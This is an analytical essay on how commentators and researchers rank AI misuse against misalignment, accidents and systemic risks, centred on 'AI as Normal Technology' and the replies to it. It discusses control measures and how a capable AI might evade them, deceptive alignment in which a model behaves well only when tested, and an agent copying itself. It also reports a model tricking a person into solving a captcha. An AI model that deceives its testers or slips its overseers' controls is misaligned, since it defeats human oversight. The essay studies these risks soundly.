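A week after the statement, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a long rebuttal of AI fears, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). He rejected the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, and cause crippling inequality, but he accepted the fear that it will help bad people do bad things.

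Andreessen called the first fear a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that evolution never prepared it for a struggle to survive. It therefore "doesn't have goals", he wrote, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Zador and LeCun had made the same point about evolution in 2019, but Andreessen added the claim that only living things have goals. That claim is weak, since Stuart Russell's coffee robot had a reason to disable a person without being alive. The toaster comparison also does little to answer the important question of whether a capable program could come to work towards something nobody intended.

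Andreessen also complained that people who fear an AI takeover offer no testable hypothesis and no way to know when danger is near. That was a fair complaint in 2023, but nobody could test his own claim about all future AI then either.

He had no doubt that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he thought this was close to a tautology, since people can also do harm with fire and rocks. In the full text on the website of his firm, a16z, he argued against a ban. Free courses and open-source programs had already spread the knowledge of how to build AI, and he thought only a world government that monitored every computer could stop the spread. He proposed that the authorities enforce existing laws instead, because he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was not already a crime. He also proposed that governments and companies use AI to defend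 against hackers, terrorists and biological attacks.

Laws do little about a catastrophe after it has happened, and Andreessen said prevention should come first. Most of his plan therefore depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. His only evidence for this was that both sides would have the same capabilities, which is not enough because a defender may have to protect thousands of systems while an attacker needs to get into only one.

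Near the end of the essay he added a sixth risk, "probably the scariest at all". He wrote that the single greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. So Andreessen did not put criminals and terrorists first, although he held the tool view about as firmly as anyone. The authoritarian control he feared could count as misuse, since a government would be using AI to harm people deliberately, and misuse by one state would then come first on his list. But he wanted the United States and its allies to build AI as fast as possible, which someone worried mainly about misuse would not usually recommend.

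Andreessen's five fears do not include accidents, even though he predicted that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". Faulty software with that much control could cause a disaster that nobody intended. His essay gives reasons to rank misuse above misalignment, job losses and inequality, but not above accidents. His position hardened later in the year. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported that his next manifesto listed "existential risk" and "sustainability" as enemy ideas.

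### Marcus and mediocre AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, doubted how capable AI was, and this led him to worry about misuse. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, written in late March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, he said that large language models had little to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He did not see rapid self-improvement as an immediate possibility, but he argued that a system could cause serious problems without being superintelligent. His near-term worry was "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI, meaning unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that has access to the outside world. A company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any other software.

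Marcus thought power mattered more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. "A single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world," he wrote. OpenAI had reported that a language model tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Marcus argued that criminals could use such a model to cause all kinds of mayhem. He also cited a new report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which warned that language models would let fraudsters write convincing messages faster and in much larger numbers, imitate a particular person's style, and gather information useful to terrorists.

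Marcus then suggested that terrorism assisted by language models, perhaps together with mass propaganda, could lead to nuclear war or to the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He said he had "no earthly idea" how likely this was, and that the 1% figure he had posted on Twitter was only a thought experiment. The Europol passages he quoted are good evidence that ordinary crime would increase, but much weaker evidence for a risk of nuclear war, which would require several further steps that neither Europol nor Marcus examined.

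Mediocre AI can also do harm when nobody intends it. In *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, Marcus described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an article that reported the opposite. He wrote that he was afraid of GPT because it was "too stupid". His category of mediocre AI includes both accidents like this one and deliberate misuse, and he did not separate them.

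Marcus also declined to rank risks. When Dan Brickley, a Google researcher, asked where AI belonged among the world's other dangers, Marcus called such rank-ordering "a bit of a red-herring", since doctors should work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. This is sound advice as long as there is enough effort for both. Someone with a fixed budget has to choose, but should compare how much risk the next dollar would remove, because the largest risk may not be the cheapest to reduce.

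A reader ranked misuse above misalignment, commenting under the post that the risk at the time was "not malevolent AI but malevolent humans using AI". That ranking was the reader's own; Marcus asked people to think a lot more about criminals and terrorists and to stop worrying *only* about a robot takeover. He also described current models as a dress rehearsal for future systems that might be even harder to control.

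According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), Marcus signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in AI development but did not sign the extinction statement in May. He told Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete.

Marcus's remarks about AI's abilities described GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot in the spring of 2023 and are now dated. His argument about access has held up better because it does not depend on AI staying mediocre. A stronger system could presumably do more damage than a weak one with the same access.

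### Lanier's mash-up

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, published "There Is No A.I." in the New Yorker on 20 April 2023, according to *Current Top Links*, his list of his own writings. He explained the essay soon afterwards in an interview with UnHerd. He said that a model such as GPT is a "giant mash-up" of things people have made, and that it is better to regard it as a new form of collaboration between those people than as an alien intelligence.

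Lanier's reasons were practical, since he did not think logic or evidence could settle whether a machine has inner experience. He argued that people who treat AI as a new kind of creature do not know how to regulate it or even how to define harm, so they stand in awe of it and do nothing. If they treat it as human work, they can trace an output back to the people whose writing or pictures contributed to it, and perhaps pay them. He refused to sign the March letter because he thought it mystified the technology.

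Lanier's claim is different in kind from Andreessen's. The argument for ranking misuse first depends on AI actually having no goals of its own, while Lanier was recommending a way to think about AI. His recommendation could be wise even if some systems later developed unintended goals. Lanier did predict that scenarios like *The Terminator* would become "vanishingly unlikely" if people treated AI as a human project, but that makes safety depend on how people behave.

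Lanier's main example was the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice because of a module that automatically corrected the aircraft's flight, killing hundreds of people. He blamed the way Boeing sold the aircraft, trained pilots and withheld information about the module, but thought the module itself was probably useful. He expected any harm from large AI models to come from similar circumstances around their use. Like the Uber crash, the Boeing crashes involved human responsibility but not misuse, because nobody at Boeing wanted the aircraft to crash.

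Lanier took the risk of extinction seriously. In a Guardian interview excerpted by REDEF, he said the danger was that people would use technology to become "mutually unintelligible" and in effect "die through insanity". He told UnHerd that simple social media algorithms had made people slightly more vain, paranoid and irritable, which had been enough to change politics. Futurism quoted him as saying that AI can produce fake news faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale, and that this is where "we might see our extinction".

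Most of what Lanier describes is a systemic risk, a gradual loss of shared understanding that no single person intends. A government that used AI to flood another country with fake news would be misusing it, but he discussed malicious states only when the interviewer asked about them. He said that Russia had one of the worst records of misusing the internet but lacked the computing resources for very large models. He worried "a little bit more" about China, which he said might use data from TikTok on the morning of an invasion of Taiwan.

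All three of these writers blamed people, but each blamed different people, and Lanier mostly blamed those who intended no catastrophe. None of them ranked misuse by criminals or terrorists as the greatest source of risk.

### A survey of AI experts

Severin Field surveyed a wider group for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he was doing the study. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, people in industry 16% and safety researchers 9%.

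To write the questions, Field transcribed 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five statements are the most relevant here.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
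|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

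The safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most, so small differences in that column mean little.

Field found two clusters of beliefs and called them "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected AI to be a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that they could switch off a misbehaving AI. They preferred to see AGI sooner and knew fewer terms from safety research. People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge in AI tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe, and they knew more of the terms.

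Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence fairly well, 29% agreed that future AIs would be tools, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the idea far-fetched has little reason to read about it.

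To test persuasion, Field gave each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, and a short excerpt teaches little, but the result does not support the view that more reading would change sceptics' minds.

The survey did not measure how people rank misuse. None of its statements was about attackers, and the phrase "catastrophic risks from advanced AI" covers misuse as well as misalignment. A respondent who thinks AI is a tool and that catastrophic risks are overstated may well think misuse is overstated too. Misuse came up mainly in the reading test, where Field used a *Wired* article about blocking malicious use of AI as the neutral comparison because it did not mention AGI or existential risk.

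People can see AIs as tools and still take catastrophic risks seriously. In the survey, 37% agreed that AIs would be tools and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, the total of 114% means that at least 14% of respondents agreed with both, which is more than a third of those who held the tool view. It is unknown which risks they had in mind. In the selected written answers, one person thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is close to misuse. Another pointed to slow structural harms such as inequality and the erosion of a shared view of the world.

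The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), written by 75 experts, gave another explanation for disagreement about dangers such as AI-enabled attacks and loss of control. It traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what steps society would take to limit the dangers, and how well those steps would work. Whether AI has goals is not among these reasons. Two people who agree that AI is a tool could therefore still disagree about misuse because one of them expects better defences.

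### Whether a weak AI can help an attacker

The consistency objection is that anyone who doubts that AI could do much harm by itself seems obliged to doubt that it could help a terrorist much. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs made a related complaint in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay. He accused Andreessen of a bait and switch for promising every child an infinitely patient and knowledgeable AI tutor when discussing benefits, but describing AI as only code that did not want anything when discussing dangers.

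Jacobs also objected to Andreessen's prediction that AI advisers would reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. He replied that leaders often go to war wanting to kill many people, and that advanced AI would help them do it. Jacobs did not believe in an AI takeover and saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone. He criticized Andreessen for changing his description of AI to suit each argument.

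The best reply to the consistency objection is that a malicious person supplies what the AI lacks. An AI that has no goals, plans badly and loses track of long tasks might still be able to answer a technical question that has stopped an attacker for months. Marcus's remark about the idiot with the nuclear codes rests on a similar idea, that someone with only some of a supervillain's abilities can do great harm.

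A simple model shows when the reply works. Suppose an attack succeeds only if every ingredient is in place. For each ingredient *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the person can supply it and *a*ᵢ the probability that the AI can. Assume that these probabilities are independent and that, when they work together, whichever of the two is better at an ingredient handles it. The chance of success is then

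- the product of all the *p*ᵢ for the person alone,
- the product of all the *a*ᵢ for the AI alone, and
- the product of the larger of *p*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ for the two together.

Here are some invented numbers for a determined amateur.

| Ingredient | Amateur | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | 1 | 0 |
| Planning and persistence | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Technical knowledge | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Success alone | 0.08 | 0 |

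Together, the amateur and the AI succeed with probability 1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, six times the amateur's chance alone, although the AI could not have carried out the attack by itself. An expert whose own technical knowledge is 0.9 would gain nothing from the same AI, because an AI provides uplift only where it is better than the attacker at something the attack requires.

The reply therefore works against someone who doubts that AI has goals or persistence, but not against someone who also doubts its technical knowledge. If the AI's figure for knowledge falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the amateur gains nothing from it either. A sceptic has to specify which ability AI lacks, and calling AI "just a tool" leaves that unclear.

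The reply also doesn't establish how large the risk is. Suppose the attack also needs materials and laboratory skill, and that both the amateur and the AI have only a 1% chance of supplying them. The AI still makes success six times as likely, but the chance rises from 0.08% to 0.48%. Whether that is alarming depends on how many people would attempt the attack and how many it would kill.

Andreessen's position largely withstands the objection. He denied that AI would have goals but expected it to be enormously capable, so he could consistently expect it to help attackers. He should probably have worried about misuse more than he did. Marcus's position is harder to defend because he also doubted AI's abilities. The model depends on attackers recognising a good answer, and an amateur working with an unreliable chatbot often cannot. That hardly matters to a fraudster who sends thousands of messages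 and needs only a few to succeed, but one wrong instruction could ruin a biological weapon. Marcus's argument is therefore convincing for large-scale crime but much less so for his scenario of a deliberately spread pathogen.

### Marginal risk

The consistency objection is about whether AI can help attackers at all. In 2024, a debate about open models turned to how much it helps them. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After release, the developer cannot recall the copies or reliably stop people from removing the safeguards.

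People on both sides of that debate needed a way to compare the danger with what attackers could already do. Marginal risk is the harm a new technology makes possible beyond what existing tools allow:

marginal risk = *R*(with the new model) − *R*(with existing tools only).

A chatbot's instructions for making a poison may look alarming, but the marginal risk is close to zero if any library has a book with the same instructions. Andreessen's claim that people can use any tool for harm is nearly a tautology. The marginal risk test makes it somewhat more informative by requiring an estimate of the extra harm, which he did not give. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor used similar reasoning to claim that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

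Studies of uplift usually try to measure an attacker's chance of success, but marginal risk is broader. In the kind of fraud that Europol described, if a criminal sends 1,000 messages by hand and 1% of the recipients fall for them, there are 10 victims. If he uses a language model to send 50,000 messages of the same quality, there are 500. The success rate per message is the same, but 490 more people have lost money. A study that looked only at the quality of the messages would miss this harm. If AI also improves email providers' filters, the true marginal risk is smaller than 490 victims.

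The result depends heavily on which existing tools a model is compared with. A capable open model may add a good deal of risk compared with the internet alone, but it may add very little compared with the models people can already download. Suppose ten developers in turn release models that each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points over the one before. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the chance has risen by a full percentage point. The test is still worth using, but a government concerned with total risk should also measure each model against a fixed starting point.

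A commentary in Fortune (2024) based its policy argument on marginal risk. It praised measures that extended existing law to new technology, such as task forces on internet crimes against children, and judged that export restrictions on computer chips had produced limited but probably positive results. It argued that attempts to regulate mathematics or to put backdoors in encryption had always failed, and that similar approaches to AI would fail too "absent a material change in marginal risk". That condition makes the conclusion depend on what AI systems could do at the time, so a judgement that was reasonable in December 2024 could become wrong when more capable models arrived.

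Applied consistently, the test can also lower misuse in a ranking. Terrorists and criminals existed before AI, so AI accounts for only part of the danger they pose, but it accounts for all of the danger from misaligned AI. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic deliberate attack is 1% without AI and 1.2% with it, while the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 0.3%. A catastrophe is then four times as likely to come from a deliberate attack as from misalignment. But misalignment ranks first by this test, because it adds 0.3 percentage points of risk and AI misuse adds only 0.2.

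## April 2025: "AI as Normal Technology" and how it orders the risks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute on 14 April 2025. The paper is one of the fullest defences of the tool view. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, so they expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it.

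The essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then become far more capable. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two as opposites. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, and his colleagues replied that summer in the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor responded to parts of the reply in September, in a guide to their essay published in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology.

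### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate. They prefer to talk about capability, meaning what a system can do, and power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI could escape human control in three steps.

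1. AI systems become more and more capable.
2. The capable systems acquire power.
3. People lose control of the powerful systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they want to prevent capable systems from becoming powerful by limiting what those systems can access. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that this is possible, so they focus on alignment, which means getting an AI to act as people intend even if it becomes powerful.

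This differs from Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI may have goals of its own, because an AI with unwanted goals can do little harm without access to money, weapons or important computer systems. They rely instead on people not giving AI enough power for its goals to matter. Evidence that an AI had developed an unwanted goal would not refute their argument, but evidence that companies were giving such systems broad access would count heavily against it.

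Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use it. Chess programs win because they calculate fast, but few real tasks require superhuman speed. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in these tasks comes from chance, which greater intelligence cannot remove.

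Alexander and his colleagues agree that some forecasting error is unavoidable but see no reason for the limit to be at the human level. Someone looking for that limit in 1980 might have picked professional pundits. Researchers later found amateurs who did much better, and teams of those amateurs using software then improved on that. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that the comparison is true by construction, because it credits every improvement in AI to the person using it. The blogger's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins. People had reached about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90% for reasons that had little to do with speed. The post also cites a Forecasting Research Institute projection that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

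In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed biological limit. Better data and tools, including AI, improve human forecasting, so progress in AI can improve human forecasts as well as AI ones. Their position is consistent, but it makes the claim less useful for safety. A person with an AI can always match the AI by accepting its answer, as chess players eventually did. Control depends on whether the person can tell when the answer is bad, which equal scores do not show.

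### Slow adoption and fast attackers

The essay's economic argument distinguishes between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this process with the adoption of electricity. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories did not gain much until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

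Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could use evidence that a doctor already suspected the disease.

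Alexander and his colleagues think these examples come from the most cautious organisations, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement. They are also less concerned with hospitals than with AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures mix trivial and serious uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently measured different things, and neither measured how much authority doctors give the answers.

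Slow adoption of AI protects people from some catastrophic risks but not others. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI system cannot suffer a disaster from relying on it during those years. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They said their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Because slow adoption delays accidents but not attacks, there is a reason to rank misuse above accidents and misalignment in the near term, although Narayanan and Kapoor do not draw that conclusion themselves.

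### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI mostly through safeguards outside the model. They reject the idea that a person must approve every action, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. Gwern made the same point about trading firms but concluded that firms would remove the overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are many options between approving everything and trusting the AI completely. Operators can audit a system before using it and monitor it for unusual behaviour. They can also add circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold, make its actions reversible, and give it only the access it needs, which security engineers call "least privilege".

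The firm that told its agent to cut the cloud-computing bill could let it switch servers off but not delete their contents, and have the system stop automatically after ten shutdowns in an hour. If the agent switched off the server with the only backup of the customer records, an engineer could switch the server back on. These safeguards would work whether the agent had misunderstood the instruction or ignored what it knew about the backup.

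Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to detect bad systems early. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible took the instruction literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owner would immediately shut it down and have it redesigned. They argue that any AI must perform reliably in minor tasks before people trust it with important ones, so an over-literal system would never gain access to the world's resources.

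This is convincing for frequent failures. If a system does something unacceptable in 5% of tasks, it has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 independent trials. But a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of passing the same trials, and would fail about 100 times in a million uses. A system that can recognise tests and behaves well only during them will pass every time.

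Narayanan and Kapoor discuss that last possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and rely on further safeguards if the model deceives them anyway. These are real advantages, but the essay describes no test of them against a highly capable system trying to evade them.

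Alexander and his colleagues question whether organisations will test AI as carefully as the argument assumes. Shortly before they wrote, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. They also mention that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's developer, at around that time. Even if a chatbot's posts are the sort of minor task in which faults should appear first, as a defender could say, Grok's public failure apparently did not delay its developer's access to a more important setting.

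Alexander and his colleagues' larger objection is that control will stop working as AI improves. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and not-Mossad. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal but not Mossad. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their employees are secretly working for an enemy. Alexander and his colleagues think developers will have the same reason to care about the loyalties of a very capable AI. They value control as a way to gain time while AI is close to human ability, and agree that it might work indefinitely if AI never went much beyond that.

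Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer the Mossad comparison in their guide. They felt that Alexander had talked past them and declined to reply point by point. They wrote that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also denied that self-improvement would make AI superintelligent, arguing that an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. But in a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. The disagreement about control is therefore partly about how capable AI will become, though Narayanan and Kapoor try to make their argument independent of that.

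### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss five kinds of risk: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They expect companies to prevent most accidents because they are bad for business, with safety regulation where that incentive is too weak. They mention one possible catastrophic accident, in which a single company's AI agent controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, destroying data on an enormous scale. They blame this mainly on the concentration of power in one company. If a less prominent company's agent escaped and copied itself, they would classify that as misalignment, so their optimism about accidents does not cover it.

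"AI as Normal Technology" defines an arms race as competitors deploying AI with too little oversight because careful firms would lose to careless ones. The paper calls this an old problem that regulators know how to handle, as they did with steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. Among self-driving car companies, the reputedly careful Waymo has done well, whereas Cruise was due to close in 2025 and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, the paper's counterexample, harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to prove than harm from a car, and both competition and regulators have done less to make companies careful.

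"AI as Normal Technology" treats races between countries as a smaller worry because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them. It compares AI with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But this comparison works only because the paper excludes military AI, on the grounds that this involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis.

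"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI, which is a large omission in any ranking of catastrophic risks. Alexander and his colleagues appreciate the honesty of the exclusion but consider the military central to arms races. Armed forces depend on AI from civilian companies, so military competition could discourage a government from regulating those companies. The essay also does not cover Zwetsloot and Dafoe's earlier suggestion that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, so it provides no support for ranking misuse above that danger.

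### Phishing and pathogens

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that whether a use of AI is malicious depends on its context. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker tries to trick an employee of a large company into revealing a password. The attacker uses AI to search social media for employees who have posted personal details, write each one a convincing message, and exploit the accounts of those who respond. No single step is obviously malicious, since a marketing department might also ask for a persuasive, personalised email, and only the attacker's software contains the whole plan.

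A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. A model could judge requests better with access to each user's private data, but that would breach the principle of least privilege and give thieves a new target. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training a model to refuse can discourage casual wrongdoers but cannot be the main defence. They would put that "downstream" of the model, where the attack has to succeed. For phishing, this includes email filters, browsers that block dangerous sites and training for employees. These defences already work against human fraudsters and do not depend on which model wrote the message.

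Shah and colleagues put more weight on keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. The better approach probably depends on the request. A sales email and a phishing email can be identical, but few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. The phishing example is therefore a good argument against relying on refusals to prevent fraud, but a weaker one against using them to prevent the creation of biological weapons.

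Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk from biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. But they do not count bioterrorism as an AI risk, because they think restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment will stop attackers whether or not they have used AI. This reasoning is much like the marginal risk test. They also argue that AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first. Google, for example, has used language models to find more security flaws in open-source software. If a developer made its models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

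The blogger oliviahelens calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk and says leading models already give meaningful uplift, but cites no study that measured that uplift.

Even if existing defences are the right kind, they may need to be much stronger. Suppose that 10 capable groups attempt a biological attack and that controls on materials stop 90% of them, so one succeeds. If AI raises the number of groups to 100, the same controls let 10 attacks through. To get back to one, the controls would have to stop 99%. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this when they write that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, and that it would be good if AI made the problem more urgent. They object to labelling it an AI problem because they think the label would direct effort towards restricting models and away from protecting people.

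### An asteroid and a nuclear war

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and research could show this. For example, in early 2025, astronomers put the probability that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements resolved the question. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about events that have not happened yet, and no measurement will remove it. They think misalignment is like the asteroid because it depends on assumptions about how AI systems will work, which may be false.

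A speculative risk need not be a small one. Let *q* be the probability that the assumptions behind a risk are true, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if they are. The overall probability is

*q* × *r*.

For nuclear war, *q* is 1, because everyone knows it is possible, and *r* is 10% in the example. If *q* for misalignment were 20% and *r* were 50%, the overall probability would also be 10%, and someone who had to act immediately would have equal reason to fear both. For misalignment, though, research could change the estimate to either zero or 50%, which makes that research unusually valuable. Astronomers measured YR4 again even though the danger was speculative.

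Alexander and his colleagues argue that the distinction fails even for nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of users put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change these estimates. Alexander and his colleagues accept that misalignment is harder to forecast, but consider the difference one of degree. The blogger oliviahelens argues that misalignment resembles nuclear war more than the asteroid, because it depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI and no single measurement could settle the question.

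This objection seems right about part of the problem. Researchers might learn from experiments whether a particular training method produces power-seeking systems, but whether a company will deploy such a system anyway depends on future choices. Good research would therefore reduce only one of these two kinds of uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment.

Alexander and his colleagues also think it is dangerous to give speculative risks low priority. They recall an article that the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on 3 March 2020, when some people expected the new coronavirus to keep growing exponentially and others thought disaster unlikely because most of the world rarely changes quickly. Predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries as in China. They conclude that people who are deeply uncertain about a risk should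 not act as if they were certain of safety. Covid is a favourable example for their side, and they admit that other scares came to nothing, but their reasoning does not depend on Covid being typical.

It is less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ignoring misalignment. Alexander and his colleagues concede that they are inferring this. "AI as Normal Technology" recommends more research to reduce the uncertainty, and describes defences against misuse, such as better cybersecurity, that would also limit a misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they argue that nobody has a record of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate it. They can therefore say that the risk from misalignment is less well established than the risk from misuse, but not that its probability multiplied by its severity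 is smaller.

### The order they give

| Risk | Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Companies usually have good reason to prevent them | Safeguards around the system, and safety rules |
| Arms races | An old problem that differs between industries | Regulation of each industry |
| Misuse | Real, but largely an existing danger | Defences where attacks take place |
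| Misalignment | By far the most speculative | Tests for deception, and the same defences as for misuse |
| Systemic risks | Far more important than the others if AI is normal technology | Protecting democratic institutions and preventing concentrated power |

Narayanan and Kapoor put systemic risks first, including inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of democracy. They write that these become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks if AI is normal technology, because they expect people and organisations to pursue their own interests with AI and so make existing problems worse, as industrialists did in the Industrial Revolution. They class these harms as less than catastrophic and think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

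"AI as Normal Technology" ranks misuse above misalignment. It expresses more concern about people who use AI "for their own ends" than about uncontrollable superintelligence. Its examples include terrorism and cyberwarfare, but it describes business practices that increase inequality as the most common case. The essay does not argue for putting misuse above every other risk.

If one counts only catastrophes, systemic risks drop out of the comparison because "AI as Normal Technology" defines them to exclude catastrophes. Misuse still ranks above misalignment, but the essay does not compare misuse with accidents or arms races. The boundary between misuse and systemic risk is also uncertain. A government that deliberately uses AI to monitor and imprison its critics is misusing it, yet the essay lists mass surveillance and authoritarianism as systemic risks. Moving them to misuse would make misuse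 look considerably more important without changing any belief about the world.

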